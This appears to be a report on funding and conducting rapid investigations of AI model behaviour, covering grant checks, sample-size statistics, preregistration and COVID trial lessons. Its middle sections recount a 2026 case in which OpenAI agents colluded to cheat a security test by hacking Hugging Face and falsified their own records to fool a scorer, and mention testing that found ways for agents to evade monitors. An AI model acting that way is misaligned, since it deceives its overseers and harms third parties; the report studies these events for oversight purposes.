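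Conflicts of interest are a real concern in a field where most people know one another. When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers routed their remaining money through Lightcone Commons, Habryka was both a manager of the fund and the founder of the platform. Lightcone waived its 5% fee, which would have come to at most about $140,000. But a commenter on the announcement said fees were the smaller problem, since much of the money would probably go to the managers' friends and former colleagues. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field and acceptable if people acknowledged it. A former manager of the fund was less comfortable, and said one reason for not coming back was that money flowed within existing social circles with little supervision.

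Lightcone's method reduces the power of any one person. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several donors want to support the same project, they share the cost. The method protects well against one evaluator's favouritism, but poorly against favouritism that all the evaluators share.

For urgent work after a capability jump, the larger problem may be that funders never consider some of the people who could do it. If a model is unexpectedly good at designing proteins or breaking into power stations, the best person to investigate may be a biochemist or an engineer with no contacts in AI safety. That person could apply to a fund with an open, one-page application, but not to one that only considers nominated researchers.

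Funders could test for favouritism fairly easily. If a fund applies a lower standard to people it knows, the weakest projects it approves from acquaintances should do worse than the weakest it approves from strangers. To check this, a funder would need to record, before each decision, whether the reviewer knew the applicant and how close the decision was. Someone else would then judge the results a year later without seeing those records. No AI safety fund appears to have published such a comparison.

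### Checks that speed leaves out

Besides reading a proposal, a funder has to do due diligence. This means confirming who the applicant is and checking whether the payment is legal, whether the budget makes sense and whether the research could cause harm.

BlueDot leaves some of its checks until after it has decided to fund a project. It checks claims before it pays, does not send money to certain countries, including China and India, and requires written permission for any important change of plan. Recipients send a short report within 60 days of finishing. OpenAI asked its grantees for even less during the work, only a brief email each quarter, but expected them to publish their results at the end (OpenAI). The UK's systemic grants went only to applicants with a host organisation, such as a university or business, that could receive the money. This presumably saved the government some checks,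 but it excluded the independent researchers who most need quick support.

The Long-Term Future Fund paid individuals, companies and people working close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of staff time and created legal risks, and the fund's head eventually avoided some good projects because of the trouble involved. A fund for urgent work would face the same difficulty, since many applicants wanting to test a new model in its first week would be individuals. It could prepare a standard contract for them in advance.

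Light checks make financial sense for small grants. If 2% of BlueDot's $4.3 million went to people who misused it, the loss would be $86,000. An extra hour of checking for each of the 1,359 grants, at $100 an hour, would cost about $136,000 and wouldn't catch every case. For 20 grants of $200,000 each, the same rate of misuse would lose $80,000, while an extra hour of checking per grant would cost only $2,000. In line with this reasoning, BlueDot's staff may ask for a short call if a grant is above $5,000.

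Inexpensive research can still be dangerous. A few hundred dollars of model access could be enough to find a way around a company's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and a careless researcher might publish the method before the company can fix the flaw. Funders should check proposals for this kind of work carefully, even when the grant is small. Asking on the application form who will see the results first would identify most of the cases that need a longer conversation.

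### What became of the grants

There is only patchy evidence on how quickly fast AI safety funds work, and much weaker evidence on the value of the research they pay for. No fund has published a systematic account of what its grantees found, how soon they found it and whether anyone acted on it.

The evidence on how well fast funds have worked is mostly lists of projects. The Long-Term Future Fund published detailed reports on its grants up to 2021. It then stopped requiring them because its managers were overwhelmed with applications, and moved to a database that left out some private grants. The fund issued another report in 2023, but its managers still had to write reports and answer applicants in the same few hours a week. The backlog of applications slowed the fund's decisions and made it harder to learn whether those decisions had been right.

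The fund's former chair named several grants that had turned out very well, including early support for a training programme, a podcast and a forecasting site. These may well have been excellent uses of money, but the chair picked them from hundreds of grants, and none of these three was a quick study of a new model. BlueDot likewise judges some of its less typical grants to be its most valuable.

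As with Fast Grants, there are also no comparison groups. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected 615 applications in a single year, probably including plenty from applicants who narrowly missed funding and could be followed up for comparison.

The Transformative AI Fund may improve on this record. It has promised quarterly reports with some assessment of impact, and its full-time staff ought to have time to write them. To help someone planning a fund for urgent investigations, the reports would need to include the dates of each application, answer, payment and first result, even for the slowest tenth of cases, and identify who used the findings. BlueDot could probably produce the dates now, since it already collects completion reports and has made more than a thousand grants.

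## What investigators can establish in days, weeks and months

The earlier calculations assumed that a study takes 21 days, but the time needed depends mostly on the question. A researcher may be able to show in an afternoon that a new model can deceive its user, but finding out why it does so may take months and require the developer's training data.

The table below sorts questions about a model's behaviour by the evidence they need. The times are rough judgements for a small, experienced team that already has access to everything it needs.

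| Question | Evidence needed | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Can the behaviour occur? | One clear case that others can check | Hours to days |
| How often does it occur? | Many independent runs in realistic situations | Days to weeks |
| Does it differ between models? | The same test on both models, often with hundreds of runs each | Days to weeks |
| What causes it? | Experiments that change one thing at a time, sometimes including the training | Weeks to months |
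| What does it do to people? | People who use the model, a comparison group and time for effects to appear | Months |

Early reports often answer one of the easier questions, and readers mistake that for an answer to a harder one. For example, an alarming conversation posted on release day may prove that a model can behave badly, but not that it often does or that it is worse than the model it replaced.

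### One case, or none in 300

One clear case shows that a behaviour is possible, even if it took many attempts to produce. The researcher has to record the exact version of the model, the settings and the whole conversation so others can rule out a simple explanation, such as a hint in the prompt.

Failing to find a behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose researchers run a model 300 times, independently, and never see it. If the behaviour's true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is:

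(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If the behavior under investigation doesn't appear in 300 test runs, researchers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so 3,000 clean runs put the rate below 0.1% and 30,000 put it below 0.01%.

A few days of testing can reveal a common problem in a new model but are much less useful for ruling out a rare one. If a behaviour occurs in one in 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing it. Even a rate below 1% may not be very reassuring, because a 1% rate would mean 10,000 incidents a day in a model given a million tasks a day.

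### Comparing two models

Showing that a new model misbehaves more often than the old one usually takes many more runs than finding a single case. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed for each model is approximately:

runs per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true rates. The formula gives 683 runs per model to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%. A slightly more exact version gives 686, so a careful researcher would plan for roughly 690.

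| True rates | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 690 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |

If a researcher in a hurry makes only 100 runs per model, the chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15% falls to about 19%. Any significant result is also likely to overstate the difference, because only an observed gap of about nine points or more would count as significant, and the true gap is five.

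A quick grant can often solve this problem. At 10 cents a run, the 1,380 runs for both models cost $138. If each run is a long task that costs $50, they cost $69,000, more than three times the largest micro-grant. In either case, the runs can be done in parallel if the developer allows enough traffic, so a larger budget gets the answer sooner.

### Why similar prompts count for less

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Someone who needs 300 prompts by tomorrow may write 30 situations and ask another model to write ten versions of each. If the model being tested behaves well in one version, it will probably behave well in the other nine, so they add little information.

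Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula, where m is the number of versions of each situation and r is how strongly results within a situation resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to only about 55 independent runs. Seeing no bad behaviour in them would put the rate below about 5%, instead of 1%. If r is 1, they are equivalent to 30 independent runs, and the upper limit on the rate rises to nearly 10%.

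Researchers can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same situations, because a situation unusually likely to prompt the behaviour then affects both. But to learn how often the behaviour occurs in general, they need more situations. A funder can pay for another thousand runs in minutes, but getting 270 more realistic situations takes longer because an expert has to invent them and may be busy.

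Running the same prompt many times shows how reliably a model responds to that prompt, which may be all a developer needs to know before fixing a particular flaw.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

More runs do not help if the test is faulty. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It appeared less than four months after Anthropic released one of those models. The models were given puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. In a river-crossing puzzle, the player ferries pairs of characters across in a small boat without leaving certain characters together.

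Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy collapsed to zero. They also began to write less reasoning as they approached that point, even though they had room for more. Many readers took the paper as evidence that these models don't really reason.

Within days, Alex Lawsen, then at Open Philanthropy, posted a reply that listed Anthropic's model Claude as a co-author. It pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had scored zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. It also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions didn't fit within the models' output limit. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. When Lawsen asked the models for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one.

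The reply also contained mistakes, and Lawsen later described it as a joke that spread much further than he intended. The output limit explains fewer of the failures than the reply suggested. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Apple's limit was 64,000. If each move takes about 10 tokens, eight disks need only 2,550 tokens, and the limit prevents a full answer only from 13 disks upwards. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, but easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the puzzles had solutions.

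The objection about impossible puzzles was right, and the objection about output limits was partly right. Apple's researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle. Allowing 2,500 attempts would only have made the false river-crossing result seem more certain, whereas an ordinary search program could have shown which puzzles had no solution. The paper's title also made a claim about why models failed, although the paper measured how often they failed at certain puzzles.

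### Six days at OpenAI

Impossible tasks played a part in a much more serious case a year later, in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to work together on cheating in a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes both what they found and how they worked, so it is useful evidence of what three people can do quickly.

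OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, and they worked there for six days in all. They worked mainly from a collection of agents' messages to each other and transcripts that record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down.

| Visit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 selected transcripts, and 1.2 million message entries that arrived in full late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
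| 5–6 August | The same material, with more time to study it | Evidence that the transcripts covered a minority of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had | The order of events, and the discovery that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

The early transcripts were a poor sample because OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that they covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, it supplied every transcript that a simple search had linked to the agents' main message board.

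To check that this larger set was nearly complete, the team took 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had sent each one. It found the sender of 99. The same kind of calculation as for the 300 clean runs shows that agents in the set sent more than about 95% of all messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity. A sample of 100 was enough because the team only needed to know that little was missing.

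The team had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The main answers were:

- About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat.
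- Where agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their records, they meant to fool the test's automated scorer, not people.
- The test did contribute, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way.

The investigation proved that such cooperation can occur, but it provides much less evidence about how often to expect it. The 1,200 agents were reading one another's messages, and at the height of the attack more than 90% of the active ones joined in. They therefore count as something closer to one case than to 1,200 independent cases when estimating how likely the next incident is.

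Readers also cannot conclude that the research model was more prone to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the agents OpenAI launched had been copies of the research model, the two models would have joined at the same rate.

The team could say even less about causes. Its agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The team also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it.

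An obvious experiment would have been to give the same model both the impossible tasks and repaired versions, and see whether it cheated less on the repaired ones. Without the model, the evidence about the test is suggestive but indirect. OpenAI's own report found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). This fits the idea that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat, but agents might discuss hard tasks more anyway.

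The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation would need. Outsiders would have to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation was one of these narrower inquiries.

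### Using one AI model to investigate another

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) puts the cost at about $400,000 in OpenAI credits, as much as 20 of the largest micro-grants. OpenAI provided the credits free.

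The investigators acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes they didn't notice for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It might therefore have made the agents' deception look more innocent than it was, or their teamwork more impressive. It was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

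An early automated search for deception missed the falsified records. The team found them only on its last visit, by following up on other results, and then added a search designed for them. The team eventually identified at least 96 transcripts with falsified parts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small and easy to spot, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

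Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages contain deception. An AI reader finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The people who check its work will receive 288 flagged passages, of which only 31% are real cases. With enough time they can discard the false alarms, but they won't see the 10 cases that the AI missed.

Wijk and colleagues also read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but the AI had usually selected the transcript passages. Reading its selections can expose false alarms but is a poor way to find omissions. To estimate how often the AI missed something, people would have to read a random sample of the passages it didn't select. If they read 60 and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that it had missed something in fewer than about 5% of all the unselected passages.

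A model from another company could have read the same material, which would have reduced the risk of one OpenAI model protecting another. That model would still make mistakes, and a developer may refuse to show secret transcripts to a competitor's model. The investigators judged that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but they said that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

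### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI set the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from its last week. The company could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the team's private version.

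Critics said these terms prevented real independence. In a letter to OpenAI, Congressman Greg Casar complained of "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access (Casar, 2026). He noted that they could not examine the agents' use of message boards in May or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

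A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) gives the best evidence that the limits mattered. It cites other researchers who later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew of the site by June. If so, much of this activity probably happened before the period the team could examine. The team's finding that it had most of the relevant messages could still be correct, because it applied only to the agents in the July incident.

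METR and Redwood did not accept payment for the work, and both had other funders, so neither depended on OpenAI for salaries. But METR does depend on companies for access. In METR's version of the report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction. They nevertheless stood by their conclusions, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them except where they noted it in the report.

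The admission partly supports the critics, since readers can't tell which decisions were affected. But the report also included findings that reflected badly on OpenAI, showing that hundreds of the company's agents knowingly took part in an attack. When the team said in its early drafts that the data were too incomplete for firm conclusions, OpenAI supplied more.

The terms therefore seem to have limited the questions more than they distorted the answers. Those limits were still serious, because someone deciding whether OpenAI's next model is safe would want to know about the wider pattern and the training.

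The terms were at least somewhat better than in an earlier case. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published account.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want investigators to be able to work without a company's invitation. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They propose a federal body that would have the power to demand documents and testimony and could work with groups such as METR. This would help with access and independence, but the body would still need people able to investigate.

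### Which delays money can shorten

OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the attack on 21 July, and the team published its report on 26 August, 36 days later. The time divides roughly as follows:

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21–29 July | 8 | METR, Redwood and OpenAI agreed on the questions and terms |
| 29 July – 16 August | 18 | Six days at OpenAI, with drafting, review and requests for data in between |
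| 16–26 August | 10 | Final writing, OpenAI's last review and publication |

A fast grant would have saved little time, because the investigators already had salaries and OpenAI supplied the computing. Money for more staff might have helped them read more during each visit, if OpenAI had admitted more people.

Complete data at the start would have saved much more time. The transcripts that made firm conclusions possible arrived 17 days after the team began. Some of this delay was probably unavoidable, because OpenAI said it needed substantial time to reconstruct the wider data the team had requested on 3 August. A developer that keeps its records in order before an incident could hand them over sooner.

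When investigators have access from the start, three weeks can be enough to answer a useful question. According to METR's list of its work, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks in 2026 testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. Earlier that year, a METR employee spent the same amount of time testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and also made several discoveries. These projects suited a short investigation because a single working method of evasion proves a weakness. Measuring how often real agents evade the system would have taken much longer.

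A funder deciding whether to make a fast grant could begin by asking what is holding up the answer.

| Cause of delay | Would a fast grant help? |
|---|---|
| Too few runs of a public model | Yes, if the developer allows enough traffic |
| Too few varied situations to test | Partly, if suitable experts are free |
| Too many transcripts to read | Partly, though money buys AI readers faster than skilled people |
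| No access to an unreleased model or its training data | No, because the developer decides |
| The developer's review before publication | No, unless the agreement sets a deadline |
| Waiting to see how a model affects people | Very little, since a trial like the one with biology novices needs weeks of participation |

Developers can remove part of the delay by agreeing on access in advance. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, who will work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. How much such an agreement helps an urgent investigation depends mainly on its terms. The assessors would need to know whether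 they can run unreleased models, keep their access during an incident, choose their own questions and publish by a fixed date.

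## Whether a quick study can also be rigorous

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some groups worked very quickly while keeping the safeguards that people often blame for slow research. Their experience helps show which safeguards take months and which take hours. It applies only loosely to AI, because COVID-19 remained available for study, while a company can withdraw a model at any time.

### RECOVERY

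The RECOVERY trial tested treatments on people in hospital with COVID-19. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) describes its first two years from the viewpoint of the independent committee that monitored its results. The investigators began writing the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. Within two years they had tested 14 treatments in adults and enrolled more than 45,000 patients.

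*Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the design to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s. Its organisers kept the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum so that busy hospitals could take part. RECOVERY likewise had simple entry rules and let local doctors judge which of the drugs suited a patient.

The investigators gave up some rigour for speed, but chose carefully what to give up. They used no placebos, so doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. This could bias judgements of whether a patient feels better, but it hardly affects a count of deaths within 28 days, which was the main outcome. They also started without a fixed sample size. In mid-May, once they knew about a quarter of patients were dying, they settled on 2,000 patients for each drug and 4,000 for comparison. Setting the size partway through would have been a serious fault if they had known which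 drugs were working, but only the committee and its statisticians had seen those results. An AI team could copy both choices by using outcomes that a program can score and by letting someone who hasn't seen the results decide when to stop.

The committee met every two weeks at first, which created a multiple-testing problem of its own. Anyone who checks growing data 20 times at the usual 5% threshold has about a 25% chance of a false positive. The committee therefore decided not to recommend stopping early for benefit unless the fall in deaths was at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of a chance variation in the estimate. A single check at 3 standard errors has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so for 20 checks:

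chance of at least one false alarm ≤ 20 × 0.27% = 5.4%

The true figure is lower, because successive checks share most of their patients.

Sandercock and colleagues describe four treatments on which the committee faced pressure or doubt before the results were final.

| Treatment | Early signal | Final result in RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | A *Lancet* study of hospital records linked it to 34% higher mortality | No benefit |
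| Dexamethasone | RECOVERY's own interim data suggested harm in patients who didn't need oxygen | Fewer deaths among patients on oxygen or ventilators, no reduction among the rest |
| Casirivimab and imdevimab (antibodies) | Another trial's monitors advised a pause for the sickest patients | Benefit for patients without antibodies of their own, whatever breathing support they needed |
| Tocilizumab | A press release on a trial's first 303 patients reported near-certain benefit | Benefit, in a comparison of 4,116 patients |

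The *Lancet* study appeared on 22 May 2020, and the British medicines regulator told RECOVERY's investigators to immediately stop enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine. The committee reviewed the trial's data over a holiday weekend, and the regulator let enrolment continue. RECOVERY announced its result on 5 June, 78 days after the first patient enrolled and the same day the *Lancet* retracted the study.

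Acting on the antibody warning would have stopped the trial from testing the treatment in some of the patients it was later found to help. But the tocilizumab press release was right, and patients may have been harmed by going without the drug while RECOVERY gathered more evidence. The committee's members also picked these cases for their difficulty, so early signals may usually be more reliable than they appear in the table.

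*Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* lists ten other treatments for which the RECOVERY trial has published results. Four of them reduced deaths in at least some patients, and doctors could stop spending effort on most of the others. The trial took ten days to start and about three months to produce its first results. Researchers spent most of those three months enrolling and following patients, which no shortcut in the protocol would have avoided.

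### Registered reports reviewed within days

A registered report normally spends two to three months in its first review. In March 2020 the journal Royal Society Open Science set a target of seven days for studies of COVID-19, according to the Royal Society's *Urgent call for Registered Reports on coronavirus* (2020). Its editor for registered reports, Chris Chambers, recruited volunteers who promised to return reviews within 24 to 48 hours.

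The journal came close to its target. Nature Index's *Rapid Registered Reports initiative aims to stop coronavirus researchers following false leads* describes the first two acceptances, one in psychology and one in chemistry. Four reviewers and two editors examined each plan, and the process took no more than seven days. The Royal Society's *We were surprised to see that their loneliness, depression and anxiety* (2020) reports that by May the typical first review, including second rounds, took just over a week. The title comes from a study that found no increase in loneliness, depression or anxiety among people who were isolating. A journal that chose papers by their findings might have passed over this result.

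In the final count by Chambers and Dunn (2022), the journal had received 19 plans in two and a half years. It accepted 15 in principle and rejected 3, and its authors withdrew the remaining one. Two-thirds of the accepted plans had become published papers. The reviews before and after the research took a median of 28 days in total, compared with about 125 days for the journal's ordinary articles.

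In the earlier examples, shortening the review of the plan from 60 days to eight leaves 86 useful days instead of 34 for a model that lasts 120 days, and 41 instead of zero for one that lasts 75 days.

Nearly 1,000 reviewers volunteered, about 50 for every plan submitted, so the journal was short of authors rather than reviewers. Chambers and Dunn don't explain why so few researchers submitted plans. Many may have started work before they heard of the scheme, or preferred to post results without review. After a capability jump, an AI journal might instead receive many plans and have few people free to read them.

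The reviewers were also responding to a once-in-a-generation emergency, and by 2022 the journal was preparing to end the rapid service. A journal that wanted to offer it several times a year would probably have to pay its reviewers. If four reviewers each spent five hours on a plan at $100 an hour, the review would cost $2,000. That is reasonable for a $50,000 study but about three times the size of a $650 grant, for which a time-stamped plan without review makes more sense.

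### TOGETHER

The TOGETHER trial, which Fast Grants helped fund, tested cheap existing drugs on people in Brazil who had COVID-19 but were not yet in hospital. Its best-known result concerned fluvoxamine, an antidepressant. *Effect of early treatment with fluvoxamine on risk of emergency care* (Reis, Moreira-Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared 741 people randomly assigned to the drug with 756 assigned to a placebo. The researchers had registered the trial and published their full analysis plan beforehand.

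The researchers enrolled patients to test fluvoxamine from 20 January to 5 August 2021 and stopped when the benefit passed a threshold set in advance. Later that month, before peer review, they released a preprint, as Marginal Revolution's *New fluvoxamine results from McMaster University (and Fast Grants)* (2021) reported. A journal published the paper on 28 October.

The preprint and the published paper reported nearly the same result. The risk of a long emergency visit or transfer to hospital was 0.71 times the risk on placebo in the preprint and 0.68 times in the published paper, where the plausible range was 0.52 to 0.88. Readers of the preprint had essentially the right number two months early. This was one trial with a plan that anyone could compare with the preprint, so it is weak evidence about preprints in general.

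The plan also helped prevent an exaggerated claim about deaths. Its main analysis counted every patient, and there were 17 deaths on fluvoxamine and 25 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among patients who took more than 80% of their doses, one person on fluvoxamine died, compared with 12 on placebo. But people may stop taking pills because they are getting worse, so leaving them out can make a drug look far better than it is.

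A study can register its outcome in advance and still choose a poor one. Because hospitals were full, Reis and colleagues' trial of fluvoxamine counted more than six hours of observation in an emergency unit as equivalent to admission. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration declined to authorise fluvoxamine for COVID-19, partly because it doubted that this outcome mattered enough. The NHS's *Effect of early treatment with fluvoxamine on risk of emergency care* notes that the trial also left open whether the drug helped vaccinated people or worked against the newer delta variant.

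Fast Grants could approve money within days, but enrolling the patients took 197 days. The trial's rigour added little to that time, because randomising a patient required only a text message to a pharmacist, and a less careful trial would have needed just as many patients.

### Writing the plan before the first run

Five methods from these and other studies would carry over to AI fairly easily. The days in the table are rough estimates for a three-week study of a public model.

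| Method | Error it helps prevent | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| A short time-stamped plan, written before the first run | Choosing an analysis because of its result | 1 to 2 |
| A plan written before the model exists and applied unchanged | Adjusting prompts until the new model gives the wanted result | None, if the plan is ready at release |
| Test items held back for confirmation | Mistaking a lucky or over-tuned result for a general one | Less than 1, if there are enough items |
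| Clear labels on exploratory results | Readers mistaking a lead for a tested finding | None |
| A second team paid to repeat the work | Coding mistakes and results that depend on one team's choices | 1 to 2 for the analysis, 7 to 21 for new runs |

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for the short plan. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the main outcome and how they will treat refusals or garbled answers. If another AI model grades the answers, they record its version and prompt too. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study.

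To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether AI models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could have chosen three models that seemed to agree and presented them as a check on one another.

Some economists see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can run it again. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to try hundreds of versions and report one. Sharing the code doesn't solve this, because other people can repeat the version that worked but can't see the ones the researcher abandoned.

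It is harder to prove that researchers wrote the plan before they ran the experiment. In a medical trial, researchers register the plan before patients enroll. With a public model, someone can run the experiment on Monday, write the plan on Tuesday and post the results on Friday. The time stamp shows only that the plan is older than the report. Funders could help by asking for billing records that show when the runs began.

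Some AI researchers have begun building such checks into their tests. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked every detail of the evaluation before producing any data. Their program compared the model's version name with the planned one after every request and stopped if they differed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, covers whether a test's developers posted a public plan before building it.

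Researchers cannot plan a test for a behaviour that nobody has imagined. Outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026 discovered only on the last of their three visits that some agents had falsified their own records. A plan written before the first visit would have contained no test for this. Vaccaro's template deals with part of the problem by using stages, in which researchers state in advance what they will do if, for example, the model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right. They still have to label any truly unexpected finding as exploratory in the report.

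### Writing the plan before the model exists

A researcher can't adjust prompts to suit a model that nobody has released. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) base a procedure on this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a list of the kinds of model that qualify, and then run it unchanged on the first qualifying model to be released.

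They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many scientific reviews from 2020, before powerful chatbots were public, an AI model would wrongly label as AI-written. The other was which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where neither day was lower on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. Whenever a combination produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also produced one on the next.

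| Test | False effects | Disappeared on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Their own preregistered run, both questions | 7 | 6 (86%) |

These rates are less impressive than they look. The diary test counted a false effect when at least 53 of 100 answers went in the wanted direction. If the answers were coin flips, they would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such effects would disappear on any fresh test. The procedure therefore seems good at removing flukes, but the diary result is weaker evidence that it would stop a prompt that pushes every model in the same direction. When Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who deliberately registered the most promising combination, at least 60% of the false effects still disappeared.

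Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough without also committing to a plan. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect under at least one combination, and a researcher free to try different combinations would have found it.

The typical wait for the next model was 10.3 days, and the average was 14.5. This wait is awkward for an urgent study because the next model is not the one that surprised people. But if a group registers its plan earlier, in a quiet month, the surprising model can be the first that qualifies, and the group can start on release day.

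However, an old plan may not suit a new model, as happened with ARC Prize's standard setup. In the food diary test, two Google models gave too few usable answers for their results to count. Thomas and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand when to abandon a model and which one to test instead. A group could also register two setups, one fixed and one that it may adapt within a stated budget, and report the results of both.

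A provider may change how a model behaves without changing its version name, so checking the name is not enough. Vaccaro advises saving every prompt and answer. It would also help to repeat a few dozen of the first day's prompts on the last day and compare the answers, which takes about an hour. If the provider withdraws the model partway through the study, the researchers can only report what they have, so their plan should state the minimum number of runs worth analysing.

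### Held-back items, labels and a second team

Machine learning researchers have long held back some test items while they develop a method. A group with 400 realistic situations for testing a new model can use 100 to try out prompts and graders, then run the chosen version once on the other 300. In the earlier example where the best of 20 prompts scored 59% by luck, that prompt would usually score about 50% on fresh items.

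Holding items back makes the result slightly less precise. If no bad behaviour appears, the upper limit on its rate is about 1%, compared with 0.75% if the group had used all 400. The method fails if the held-back items are reworded copies of the others, or if the group looks at the results, changes the prompt and runs the held-back items again. It also can't detect a fault that all the items share, as with Apple's impossible river-crossing puzzles.

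Researchers can label a result as exploratory in one sentence. If they do, strict rules need not discourage lucky discoveries, because researchers can still report anything they find by chance. People often drop the label when they summarise the result. Putting it in the title would help, as would stating what test could prove the finding wrong.

A second team gives stronger protection. In a hypothetical example, researchers investigate 1,000 suspected behaviours, of which 100 are real. Each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real behaviour and a 5% chance of a false positive.

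| Stage | Real behaviours found | False positives | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one study | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| After a second study confirms the first | 64 | about 2 | 97% |

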